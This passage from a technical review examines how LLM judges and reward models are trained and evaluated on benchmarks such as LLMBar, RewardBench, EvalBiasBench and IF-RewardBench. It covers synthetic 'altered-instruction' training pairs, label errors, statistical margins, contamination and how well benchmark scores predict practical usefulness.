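If the altered instruction is too close to the original, both answers may be right, which makes the label arbitrary. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) includes a training example with this problem. The user asks for the difference in percentage between 16,200 and 12,000. Both answers show the same working and reach about 35%, but one calls it the percentage difference and the other calls it the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200. The judge model that explained the verdict gave both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, then chose the first because "percentage difference" was the more specific term. Its choice matched the label, so the explanation became training material. Training on a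 pair like this teaches a judge to invent a reason for preferring one of two equal answers.

### Off-topic answers and planted errors

Park and colleagues, who identified the six biases in EvalBiasBench, also made training data to counteract them. They had GPT-4 alter instructions from four public datasets, reusing the prompt behind LLMBar's GPTInst subset. The right answer came from GPT-3.5 or the dataset, and GPT-4 wrote the off-topic one, so the off-topic answer usually looked better.

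GPT-4 also checked whether the two instructions meant the same thing. This check should catch near-paraphrases, such as the GPTInst case that changed "remorse" to "guilt". It can't catch different questions that share an answer, like those about 3D prints detaching and warping, because it doesn't include the answers. This method produced 3,062 pairs.

For another 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a plausible answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false claim, a missing part or irrelevant material. One sample answer to "Describe a type of bird" describes the kookaburra in convincing detail but says it is native to Korea. GPT-4 then checked that each answer was wrong.

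The researchers then filtered the candidate pairs by difficulty. GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 judge, which they had trained on 268,000 human preference judgments and ratings, compared the answers in each pair. If both chose correctly, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy. Together with the quality checks, this removed about 60% of the candidates. Like LLMBar's filter, this one tends to keep pairs with false labels, but here GPT-4 did the checking instead of people.

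Adding this data raised the score of one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, from 65.1% to 80.7% on Chat Hard, a gain of about 71 cases. To keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, Park and colleagues trained a second model on the new pairs plus 71,500 of the first model's training pairs, then blended the two models' weights. They didn't repeat these steps without the new pairs for comparison, so some of the gain may come from the blending.

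The blended model also got worse at some things. Its score on RewardBench's ordinary Chat section fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. On EvalBiasBench's familiar-knowledge cases, which include the fish idiom, it got 7 of 12 right, down from 11.

### Training a judge on its own correct verdicts

Wang and colleagues, at Meta, wanted a judge that explains its reasoning before giving a verdict. Training one requires written explanations as well as labels, so they had models write those too:

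1. A language model called Mixtral sorts real users' requests by type, and the researchers keep 20,582 that call for reasoning.
2. Mixtral answers each request, alters it, and answers the altered version.
3. The current judge compares the two answers 15 times, writing an explanation each time. (In the first round, Mixtral does this as well.)
4. The researchers discard every judgment whose verdict contradicts the label and keep one of the others at random. If none is left, they drop the pair.
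5. They train Llama 3 70B on the explanations and verdicts they kept. The result is the judge for the next round, though each round of training starts again from the original Llama model.

Step 4 removes bad judgments but very few bad labels. If each judgment matches the label with probability $p$, independently of the others, the pair stays in with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{15}$$

For two equally good answers, $p$ is about one half, and the pair almost always stays. Even if the label is backwards and the judge agrees with it only 10% of the time, the pair stays 79% of the time. When it does, the training data includes one of the rare explanations that defend the worse answer.

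The method still worked well on RewardBench. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows how often the judge agreed with people on MT-Bench, excluding ties.

| Judge | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| After round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 |
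| After round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 |
| After round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 |

Nearly all of the rise came from Chat Hard and Safety. The final judge still favored whichever answer came second, scoring 91.1% on RewardBench when the right answer was always second and 85.5% when it was always first.

### Altering the instruction or asking for a bad answer

A simpler method is to ask a model for a bad answer to the original instruction. When Wang and colleagues tried this with the same requests, one round of training raised the RewardBench score from the untrained model's 75.4 to 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered instructions. The simpler method therefore produced more than half of the gain. (Two tables in the paper give 83.5 and 83.9 for what appears to be the same altered-instruction run.)

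The three-point advantage is no bigger than the effect of some other choices. When Llama 3 instead of Mixtral wrote the answers and judgments, the score was 81.4. RewardBench also favours altered instructions, because Chat Hard counts for a quarter of the total and about half of its cases involve mismatched answers. A 12-point difference on Chat Hard alone would account for the whole advantage. The paper gives only the total for the simpler method, so it isn't clear whether altering the instruction trains a better judge in general.

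### EvalPlanner and J1

Two later projects at Meta kept the altered-instruction pairs but changed how the judge was trained. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) built a judge called EvalPlanner. Before it sees the answers, it uses the instruction to write a plan for assessing them, and then it carries out the plan. They trained it on 17,588 of the altered-instruction pairs and 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems.

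For each pair, the researchers sampled five plans and carried out each plan eight times, half the time with the answers swapped. They then used direct preference optimisation to make reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely than reasoning that didn't. The judge therefore also learned from its failed attempts, which the earlier method had discarded. EvalPlanner scored 93.9% on RewardBench and 89.4% on Chat Hard.

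*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used about 17,000 of the same pairs and 5,000 maths pairs to train a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge makes five attempts at each comparison. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes attempts that score above the average of the five more likely. This kind of training needs answers that a program can check, and requests for advice or stories don't have them. But when one answer in a pair is mismatched, it is labelled as the worse one, so the program only has to check which answer the judge picked.

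Training Llama 3.3 70B this way raised its RewardBench score from 85.4% to 93.3% and its Chat Hard score from 77.4% to 90.1%. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used RewardBench to choose which version of the model to keep. An 8-billion-parameter version rose from 46.1% to 80.3% on Chat Hard.

### Altering something other than the instruction

Other researchers also take the label from how the pair was made, but alter something other than the instruction. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge of answers about images with a loop like the one in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For open-ended questions, the model changes details in a good answer, so a description of a busy downtown with skyscrapers becomes one of a quiet suburb with colonial buildings. Over four rounds, the judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench, an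 image benchmark, rose from 38% to 54%, although the abstract gives 51%.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that score each step of a solution. It adds pairs in which the wrong option is a step from later in the same solution. That step may be correct in itself but comes too early, much as a mismatched answer is correct for a different request. Adding these pairs expanded the data from about 26,000 pairs based on human labels to roughly 220,000, without further labelling.

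The paper avoids using steps from other problems because they are often too easy to reject. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) provides evidence for this in judges of answers about images. Training with wrong answers made by small changes that kept the same image improved accuracy on an outside benchmark, while using wrong answers from other images made the judge worse than it was before training.

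### When the test resembles the training data

In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the Chat Hard score rose by 25 points, but agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by only one, possibly because Chat Hard was built much like the training data. In every training pair, one answer responds to a different request, so a judge can learn to look for the off-topic answer. This skill often helps on Chat Hard, but it helps much less in ordinary use, where both answers usually address the request.

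The training and test data may share other patterns. In Park and colleagues' data, as in much of LLMBar, the wrong answer tends to come from the stronger model, so a judge could do well on both by distrusting polished answers. The researchers acknowledge that their pairs introduce an opposite bias and advise using them only alongside other data. Some instructions could also appear in both sets, because both draw on Alpaca.

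Their own experiments give the clearest evidence that the resemblance matters. They trained a Llama 3 8B judge on human preference data with both kinds of new pairs, then left out each kind in turn. In the table, HHH tests whether a judge prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. The MT-Bench column combines verdicts from people and GPT-4. The top row is a weighted average of the scores they report for the parts of each test.

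| Added to the human preference data | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Planted errors only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Off-topic answers only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| Both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

The off-topic pairs raised the LLMBar score a lot but barely changed the scores on the other two tests. The planted errors raised those two scores by three to five points. They helped on LLMBar only when combined with the off-topic pairs, adding almost four points. Park and colleagues attribute the large effect of the off-topic pairs on LLMBar to their similarity to GPTInst. Adding both kinds of pairs raised accuracy on GPTInst from 73.4% to 91.8%.

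Training data built like the test cases doesn't guarantee a gain, though. The prompts for the planted errors closely follow the prompt used to create LLMBar's GPTOut subset, yet accuracy on GPTOut rose only from 59.6% to 60.6%, a difference of less than one case.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues added Park's pairs to a newer training set for two reward models. The models' sensitivity to bias on JudgeBiasBench fell slightly, from 33.3% to 29.6% for one and from 31.2% to 27.7% for the other. Neither model's RewardBench score improved, and one fell by two points. These scores fall far short of the gain of almost 16 points on Chat Hard, though RewardBench as a whole is a less sensitive test of mismatched answers.

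Zhou and colleagues then made training data based on the same 12 biases as their benchmark. With no other change to the training, this data cut the first model's sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%, while its RewardBench score fell from 89.9% to 88.9%. With their full method, which also changes how the model learns from the pairs, the model was right more often after the researchers added the biases to the test answers (80.5%) than before (75.5%). The model may have learned to treat features such as length and confident wording as signs of a bad answer, which is also a bias, or the benchmark's quality check may have left easier cases.

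The same problem affects answering models. *LIFT* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B on demands modelled on IFEval's improved its IFEval score but lowered its scores on two less similar tests. The demands' resemblance to IFEval's may not be the only cause. When the reward also covered the content of the answer, training on demands of the same style no longer produced abnormal answer lengths. The original reward probably let the model satisfy the demands while neglecting what the user had asked about.

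### Evidence from less similar tests

The small gain on MT-Bench is weak evidence against the recipe because there was little room to improve. People agree with one another in 81% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties, and Llama 3 70B already agreed with them in 77.8%. The judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators* improved more on HelpSteer2, another set of answers rated by people, going from 65.5% to 71.0%.

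Most of the Chat Hard gain didn't require training data built like the test. When Wang and colleagues replaced the mismatched pairs with human ratings from HelpSteer2, the Chat Hard score reached 70.0% after one round and 77.2% after four, compared with 69.0% and 80.3% with altered instructions.

Saha and colleagues found something similar with Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 70.2% on Chat Hard before training. Training on 2,500 maths problems raised this to 79.8%, and training on 2,500 requests with altered versions raised it to 82.9%. Maths alone therefore gave about three quarters of the improvement that the altered requests gave. Altered instructions don't always help. When Wang and colleagues trained on coding requests from the same collection of user conversations, apparently altered in the same way, the Chat Hard score fell from 58.9% to 55.9%.

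RewardBench has become less useful for comparing strong judges. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation and notes that it favours reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Whitehouse and colleagues also tested J1 on benchmarks that don't rely on altered instructions:

- RM-Bench has answers with subtle differences in content and varying styles.
- JudgeBench has difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.
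- FollowBenchEval has two answers from the same model, only one of which meets every demand in the instruction.
- PPE has one part with checkable answers and another with more than 10,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

They compared J1 with a version of the same Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples of general reasoning, but not specifically to judge.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | With general reasoning training | J1 |
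|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.4% | 86.9% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 69.5% | 80.8% | 82.7% |
| JudgeBench | 48.6% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2% | 54.6% | 69.3% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.9% | 66.1% | 66.3% |

The FollowBenchEval result is the best answer to the worry about resemblance. In each case, both answers respond to the same instruction and come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by spotting an off-topic answer or distrusting a stronger writer. J1 gained 17 points, or about 35 of the 205 cases, while general reasoning training added only about two points. But on RM-Bench, general reasoning training gave most of the improvement that J1 did.

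But J1's training included maths pairs as well as mismatched answers, so these results don't show which of the two helped. A judge from the *Self-Taught Evaluators* project, which used no maths pairs, did less well on the same tests. Saha and colleagues report that it scored 46.8% on FollowBenchEval and 48.3% on JudgeBench, compared with 44.4% and 50.3% for the untrained Llama 3.1 70B, differences of only a few cases each. It did improve on RM-Bench, from 64.9% to 73.6%. Mismatched answers may therefore help a judge check detailed demands only when combined with maths pairs or newer training methods.

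J1's agreement with human votes barely changed, though there was some room for improvement, since the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 68.0%. The training seems to have made the judge better at finding errors but not much better at predicting which answer people will like.

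## What can a score on these test sets not show?

With its best overall prompt, GPT-4 got 34 of LLMBar's 47 GPTOut cases right, or 72.3%. Another 47 cases of the same kind could easily have given a different figure. If $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4's score on GPTOut has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so its accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 85%. The margin shrinks to about 11 points after accounting for the averaging over both answer orders, which counts some cases as half right. On the 134 Neighbor cases, the margin is about 6 points.

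Because the adversarial average weights the four subsets equally, one GPTOut case moves it by 0.53 points, and one Neighbor case by only 0.19. If subset $s$ has $n_s$ cases and a score of $p_s$, the margin for the average is

$$\frac{1.96}{4}\sqrt{\sum_s \frac{p_s(1-p_s)}{n_s}}$$

GPT-4's best average on the adversarial cases is 82.8%, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. GPTOut makes up 15% of those cases but accounts for almost half of the variance used to calculate that margin.

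The weighting can change a conclusion. In Zeng and colleagues' averages, a debate between copies of GPT-4 lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 78.9%. If every case counts equally, accuracy instead went from 81.0% to 81.2%, so debate did not lower it. Debate led to four or five more wrong answers on GPTOut and about as many more right answers on Neighbor. Neither weighting is clearly right, because the subset sizes depend on how many candidates passed the filter and the manual check, not on how often such mistakes occur in practice.

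Comparing two judges on the same cases is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest, since only the cases where their results differ matter. GPT-4's best prompt got about 11 more adversarial cases right than the prompt with only the rules. That lead would be hard to explain by chance if the two prompts gave different results on 30 cases, but it could easily be luck if they differed on 60.

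The human figure is uncertain too. Two annotators agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial cases, which is compatible with a true rate from about 86% to 98%. Wen and colleagues report adversarial scores of 88.7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 88.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, which are within that range, and 85.3% for GPT-5-mini, which is just below it. They describe LLMBar as approaching saturation. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini are only about 11 cases apart.

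### Faulty labels near the top of the scale

Gemini 3 Flash missed about 36 of the 319 adversarial cases, and some of those may be errors in the labels. The audit by Land and Bikel looks for such errors with a model from educational testing. It gives the probability that a judge's verdict matches the gold label as

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the judge's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the case, and $a$ is how sharply the case separates strong judges from weak ones. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, so $c$ is the probability for a very weak judge and $d$ is the probability for a very strong one. For each case, Land and Bikel fit the curve once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$. If $d = 0$ fits the verdicts better, stronger judges tend to reject the label more often, and the case is flagged for review.

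The flagged share of 4.0% to 6.7% in LLMBar's subsets would amount to 13 to 21 adversarial cases. If Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the labels on all of these cases, they would account for a third to just over half of its misses. A two- or three-point difference between leading judges may then depend on how they handle faulty cases.

Some flagged labels are correct. Across all the benchmarks in the audit, GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged cases as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged cases. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models whose verdicts produced the flags. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of suspicious cases, but strong models could still share a bias.

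A score can't show whether a label is wrong or the case is a trap that catches strong judges more often than weak ones. In RewardBench 2's section on precise instructions, each prompt includes an added rule, such as avoiding the letter "u", and only one of the four answers obeys it. Malik and colleagues checked by hand that obeying the rule hadn't otherwise spoiled the answer, yet the audit flagged 21% of these cases. Some of the labels may reward an answer that obeys the rule and serves the user badly. But strong judges would produce the same pattern if they put helpfulness ahead of the rule, which is the mistake the section was built to detect.

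### Signs that models have learned the test

Faulty labels can help detect judges that have learned a benchmark's answers, because those judges will repeat the mistakes. A judge that reaches its own verdict should usually disagree with a wrong label.

On the preference benchmarks in the audit, which include both versions of RewardBench, the small reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B matched 78% of the suspicious labels, compared with 38% for its peers. It also leads the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues published, with 84.1% overall and 98.4% on Focus, the subset built from altered instructions.

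Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The developers trained the model on 40 million pairs from public preference data, which could have accidentally included test cases. They may also have chosen their data, or the version to release, partly by its benchmark scores. Outsiders can't check, because the developers haven't published the training data for this generation of models. A third possibility is that the model learned the same crude rule that produced the bad labels, without seeing the labels themselves. None of this shows that LLMBar's own cases entered a training set, though they have been public for years and RewardBench copied all of them.

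Malik and colleagues found a weaker sign of the same problem. Scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated more strongly for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. However, their own models came from a few base models and two data collections, and that similarity could also explain the stronger correlation.

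About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished messages from real users, and the researchers checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common test sets. This is a good defence against contamination from before the benchmark was released, but it doesn't protect against contamination in models trained afterwards.

### Longer conversations and partial failures

LLMBar's requests all come in a single message, a limit Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, so its scores don't show whether a judge can work out which earlier demands still apply in a longer conversation. Of the 842 instructions in IF-RewardBench, 202 include previous turns and 247 include a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and takes priority over the user's.

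A high score on LLMBar's adversarial cases does not show that a judge can rank answers correctly when the system prompt and the user conflict, because those cases contain no such conflicts. In one example of a conflict, the system prompt requires exactly three bullet points and the user asks for five. Most judges preferred answers that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both scored above 86% on LLMBar's adversarial cases, but on instructions drawn from an earlier test of such conflicts, their rankings were worse than chance, with correlations to the correct ranking of −0.57 for GLM-4.6 and −0.47 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

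The alterations in the 92 GPTInst cases are also fairly similar to one another, because GPT-4 usually swapped one phrase for a related one. If a judge tends to get similar alterations right or wrong together, the true margin of error is larger than the formula gives.

A high score on LLMBar is weak evidence that a judge will catch the mistakes it is now most likely to meet. A mismatched answer usually misses the request altogether, a mistake that a weak model could make on its own in 2023. Newer models more often address the right request but miss one of its several demands. The answers in IF-RewardBench come from 16 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and they met 74.6% of the demands. Judges did worse when the answers came from stronger models, and generally when an instruction contained more demands.

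IF-RewardBench has the judge rank several answers from one model. Gemini 3 Pro reached a correlation of 0.609 and humans reached 0.755 when given a list of the demands and asked to mark each one. If there were no ties, these figures would mean putting about 80% and 88% of the pairs of answers in the right order. In ordinary use, judges usually have no such list. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and GLM-4.6 from 0.422 to 0.270.

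Wen and colleagues use only pairs with a clear winner, so the judge never has to decide which of two demands matters more. Annotators also removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in style, or in which the worse answer was better written. This makes the labels cleaner, but it removes the conflict between good writing and following instructions that LLMBar was built to test. Wen and colleagues' benchmark cost about $15,000 to create, mostly because people had to check so much by hand, so it would be expensive to replace once models have learned it.

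### Marking one demand at a time

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the judge give a separate verdict of yes, partial or no on each demand. One instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The answer is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences and correct grammar, but the second contains several e's. An overall verdict would not show that only one of the three demands failed.

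The benchmark has 141 instructions with 653 demands. It also tests stability by altering the answer instead of the instruction. A language model rewords the answer or rearranges its parts, which should leave the correct labels the same. People checked 282 proposed variants and kept 201. As the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched on changed 4.0% of its verdicts on these variants, and 6.2% when the researchers kept the answer and rearranged the judge's prompt.

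Most of the discarded variants came from tightly constrained answers, which are hard to reword without breaking a rule. The stability results therefore leave out many of the answers where a small change matters most.

The labels are also very uneven. Of the 653 demands, 555 are marked "yes", 65 "no" and 33 "partial", so a judge that always says "yes" gets 85.0% right. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 85.8%. Lee and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1, which scores each label separately and gives the three scores equal weight in an average. Each label's score combines the share of its cases that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it uses that label. Always saying "yes" would give a macro-F1 of about 0.31, and the highest-scoring judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 0.637.

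Macro-F1 is the more informative score, but a third of it depends on 33 cases, the partial failures. If a judge recognised half of them, the margin of error on that share would be about 17 percentage points. In practice, judges did worst on this label, and more often marked a partial failure as fully meeting the demand. The benchmark is also small, and it doesn't test whether a judge would choose a tempting wrong answer over a right one.

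### Small edits to an agent's record

When a model works as an agent, its final message may look fine even though it ignored an error or invented a result earlier. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built Plan-RewardBench to test judges on the whole record: the conversation, the calls to outside tools such as a search engine, and what the tools returned. The records run from 2 to 64 turns.

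About 70% of the records come from ordinary runs by various models, 8% contain errors inserted by fixed rules, and 22% come from small edits by a language model. These edits change only the agent's text in a highly rated record, keeping the tool calls and their results. For example, if a user lowers the budget halfway through planning a trip, the agent in the edited record might keep using the old figure. The two records then look almost the same, and the judge has to identify the one in which the agent lost track of the request.

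This test set extends the idea of altered instructions to longer tasks, where the judges' performance fell sharply as the records grew longer. But the way a case was made no longer determines its label. Three judge models scored each record, further checks removed cases that remained unclear, and people audited 291 pairs. The two human annotators agreed well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task. Even so, most labels depend on the models' scores, and discarding unclear cases may have removed some of the hardest ones.

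### Judging answers from the same family

GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in GPTOut, and Zeng and colleagues left open whether this gave it an advantage on that subset. Their scores show no clear sign of one. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 led PaLM 2 by 13.8 points on GPTOut and by 13.0 points on the Manual subset, where the researchers wrote the wrong answers. But these subsets are so small that even a ten-point advantage could go unnoticed.

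A similar question applies to MCJudgeBench, because a Qwen model wrote all its answers. The small judge Qwen3.5-4B judged 85.3% of the demands correctly, ahead of GPT-5.2 and both Claude models. Lee and colleagues suggest that coming from the same family may have helped, and cite earlier evidence that judges favour text they would be likely to write themselves. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3.5-4B answered "yes" a lot, which is enough to score 85.0%. A fair test would have models from several families answer the same instructions, then check whether each judge is unusually lenient or strict towards its own family's answers.

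Choosing a judge from another company doesn't make its errors independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, together they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On answer pairs from RewardBench, the nine judges were worth 2.0 votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. Some of this may come from faulty labels, since judges that all choose the better answer are then all counted as wrong together. But Kohli found nearly the same number, 2.2 to 2.5, on three language tasks where 100 people had labelled each item.

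This average covers all pairs of judges, so it doesn't measure any extra similarity within a model family. The average still affects how much one can trust a panel of models as a source of labels. Plan-RewardBench used different models for writing and labelling, which prevents a model from grading its own work, but the three labelling models could still make the same mistake.

### Choosing the best of several answers

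Developers mostly want a judge benchmark to predict which judge will be useful. They often use a judge to pick the best of several generated answers. Malik and colleagues tested this use with 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 answers to each question from seven standard test sets. Average scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

Focus correlated less strongly with these results than most of the other subsets. Malik and colleagues argue that the seven test sets don't require the skill Focus measures. This is plausible, because answers to a maths problem or a factual question rarely drift to another topic. But it means the 0.87 is evidence for RewardBench 2 as a whole, not for its altered-instruction part.

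Wen and colleagues ran a test closer to instruction following. They collected 300 new requests from a chat platform, had a model write eight answers to each, and let 15 judges choose among them. These judges received no list of demands. The last column of the table gives the average share of the demands that the chosen answers met.

| Judge | LLMBar, adversarial | IF-RewardBench | Demands met by chosen answers |
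|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.7% | 0.513 | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.1% | 0.288 | 83.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1% | 0.133 | 81.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 0.456 | 85.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 0.054 | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% | 0.041 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 0.000 | 79.6% |

The 15 judges form 105 pairs. LLMBar scores put 85 of these pairs in the same order as the judges' results when choosing among eight answers, and IF-RewardBench scores put 96 in that order. LLMBar is therefore a fairly useful guide, but it is less reliable for the top judges. GPT-5-mini did best at choosing among eight answers but ranks fifth on LLMBar, behind Skywork's small model.

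The comparison favours IF-RewardBench, because the researchers labelled the new requests using the same method as the benchmark. The practical differences are also small. Gemini 3 Flash beat Llama 3.1 8B by 45 points on LLMBar, but the share of demands met by its chosen answers was only about 6 points higher.

### Training a model with the judge's scores

The link is weaker when developers use a reward model for training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, compared RewardBench scores with the quality of models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. The top models' scores lie close together, so noise or tuning to the benchmark could easily determine their order, and the result doesn't mean that a bad reward model would have done better.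 RewardBench also covers much more than LLMBar's cases, so the result doesn't show which part of RewardBench was at fault.

Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with 17 reward models, using each to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, by a standard reinforcement learning method. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low scores on RewardBench 2 were some sign of poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60.

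Whether the reward model and the model in training had a common origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then gave little or no improvement. Other benchmarks also failed to predict this. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using that reward model directly. All 17 experiments started from one small model, so the effect may differ for larger ones.
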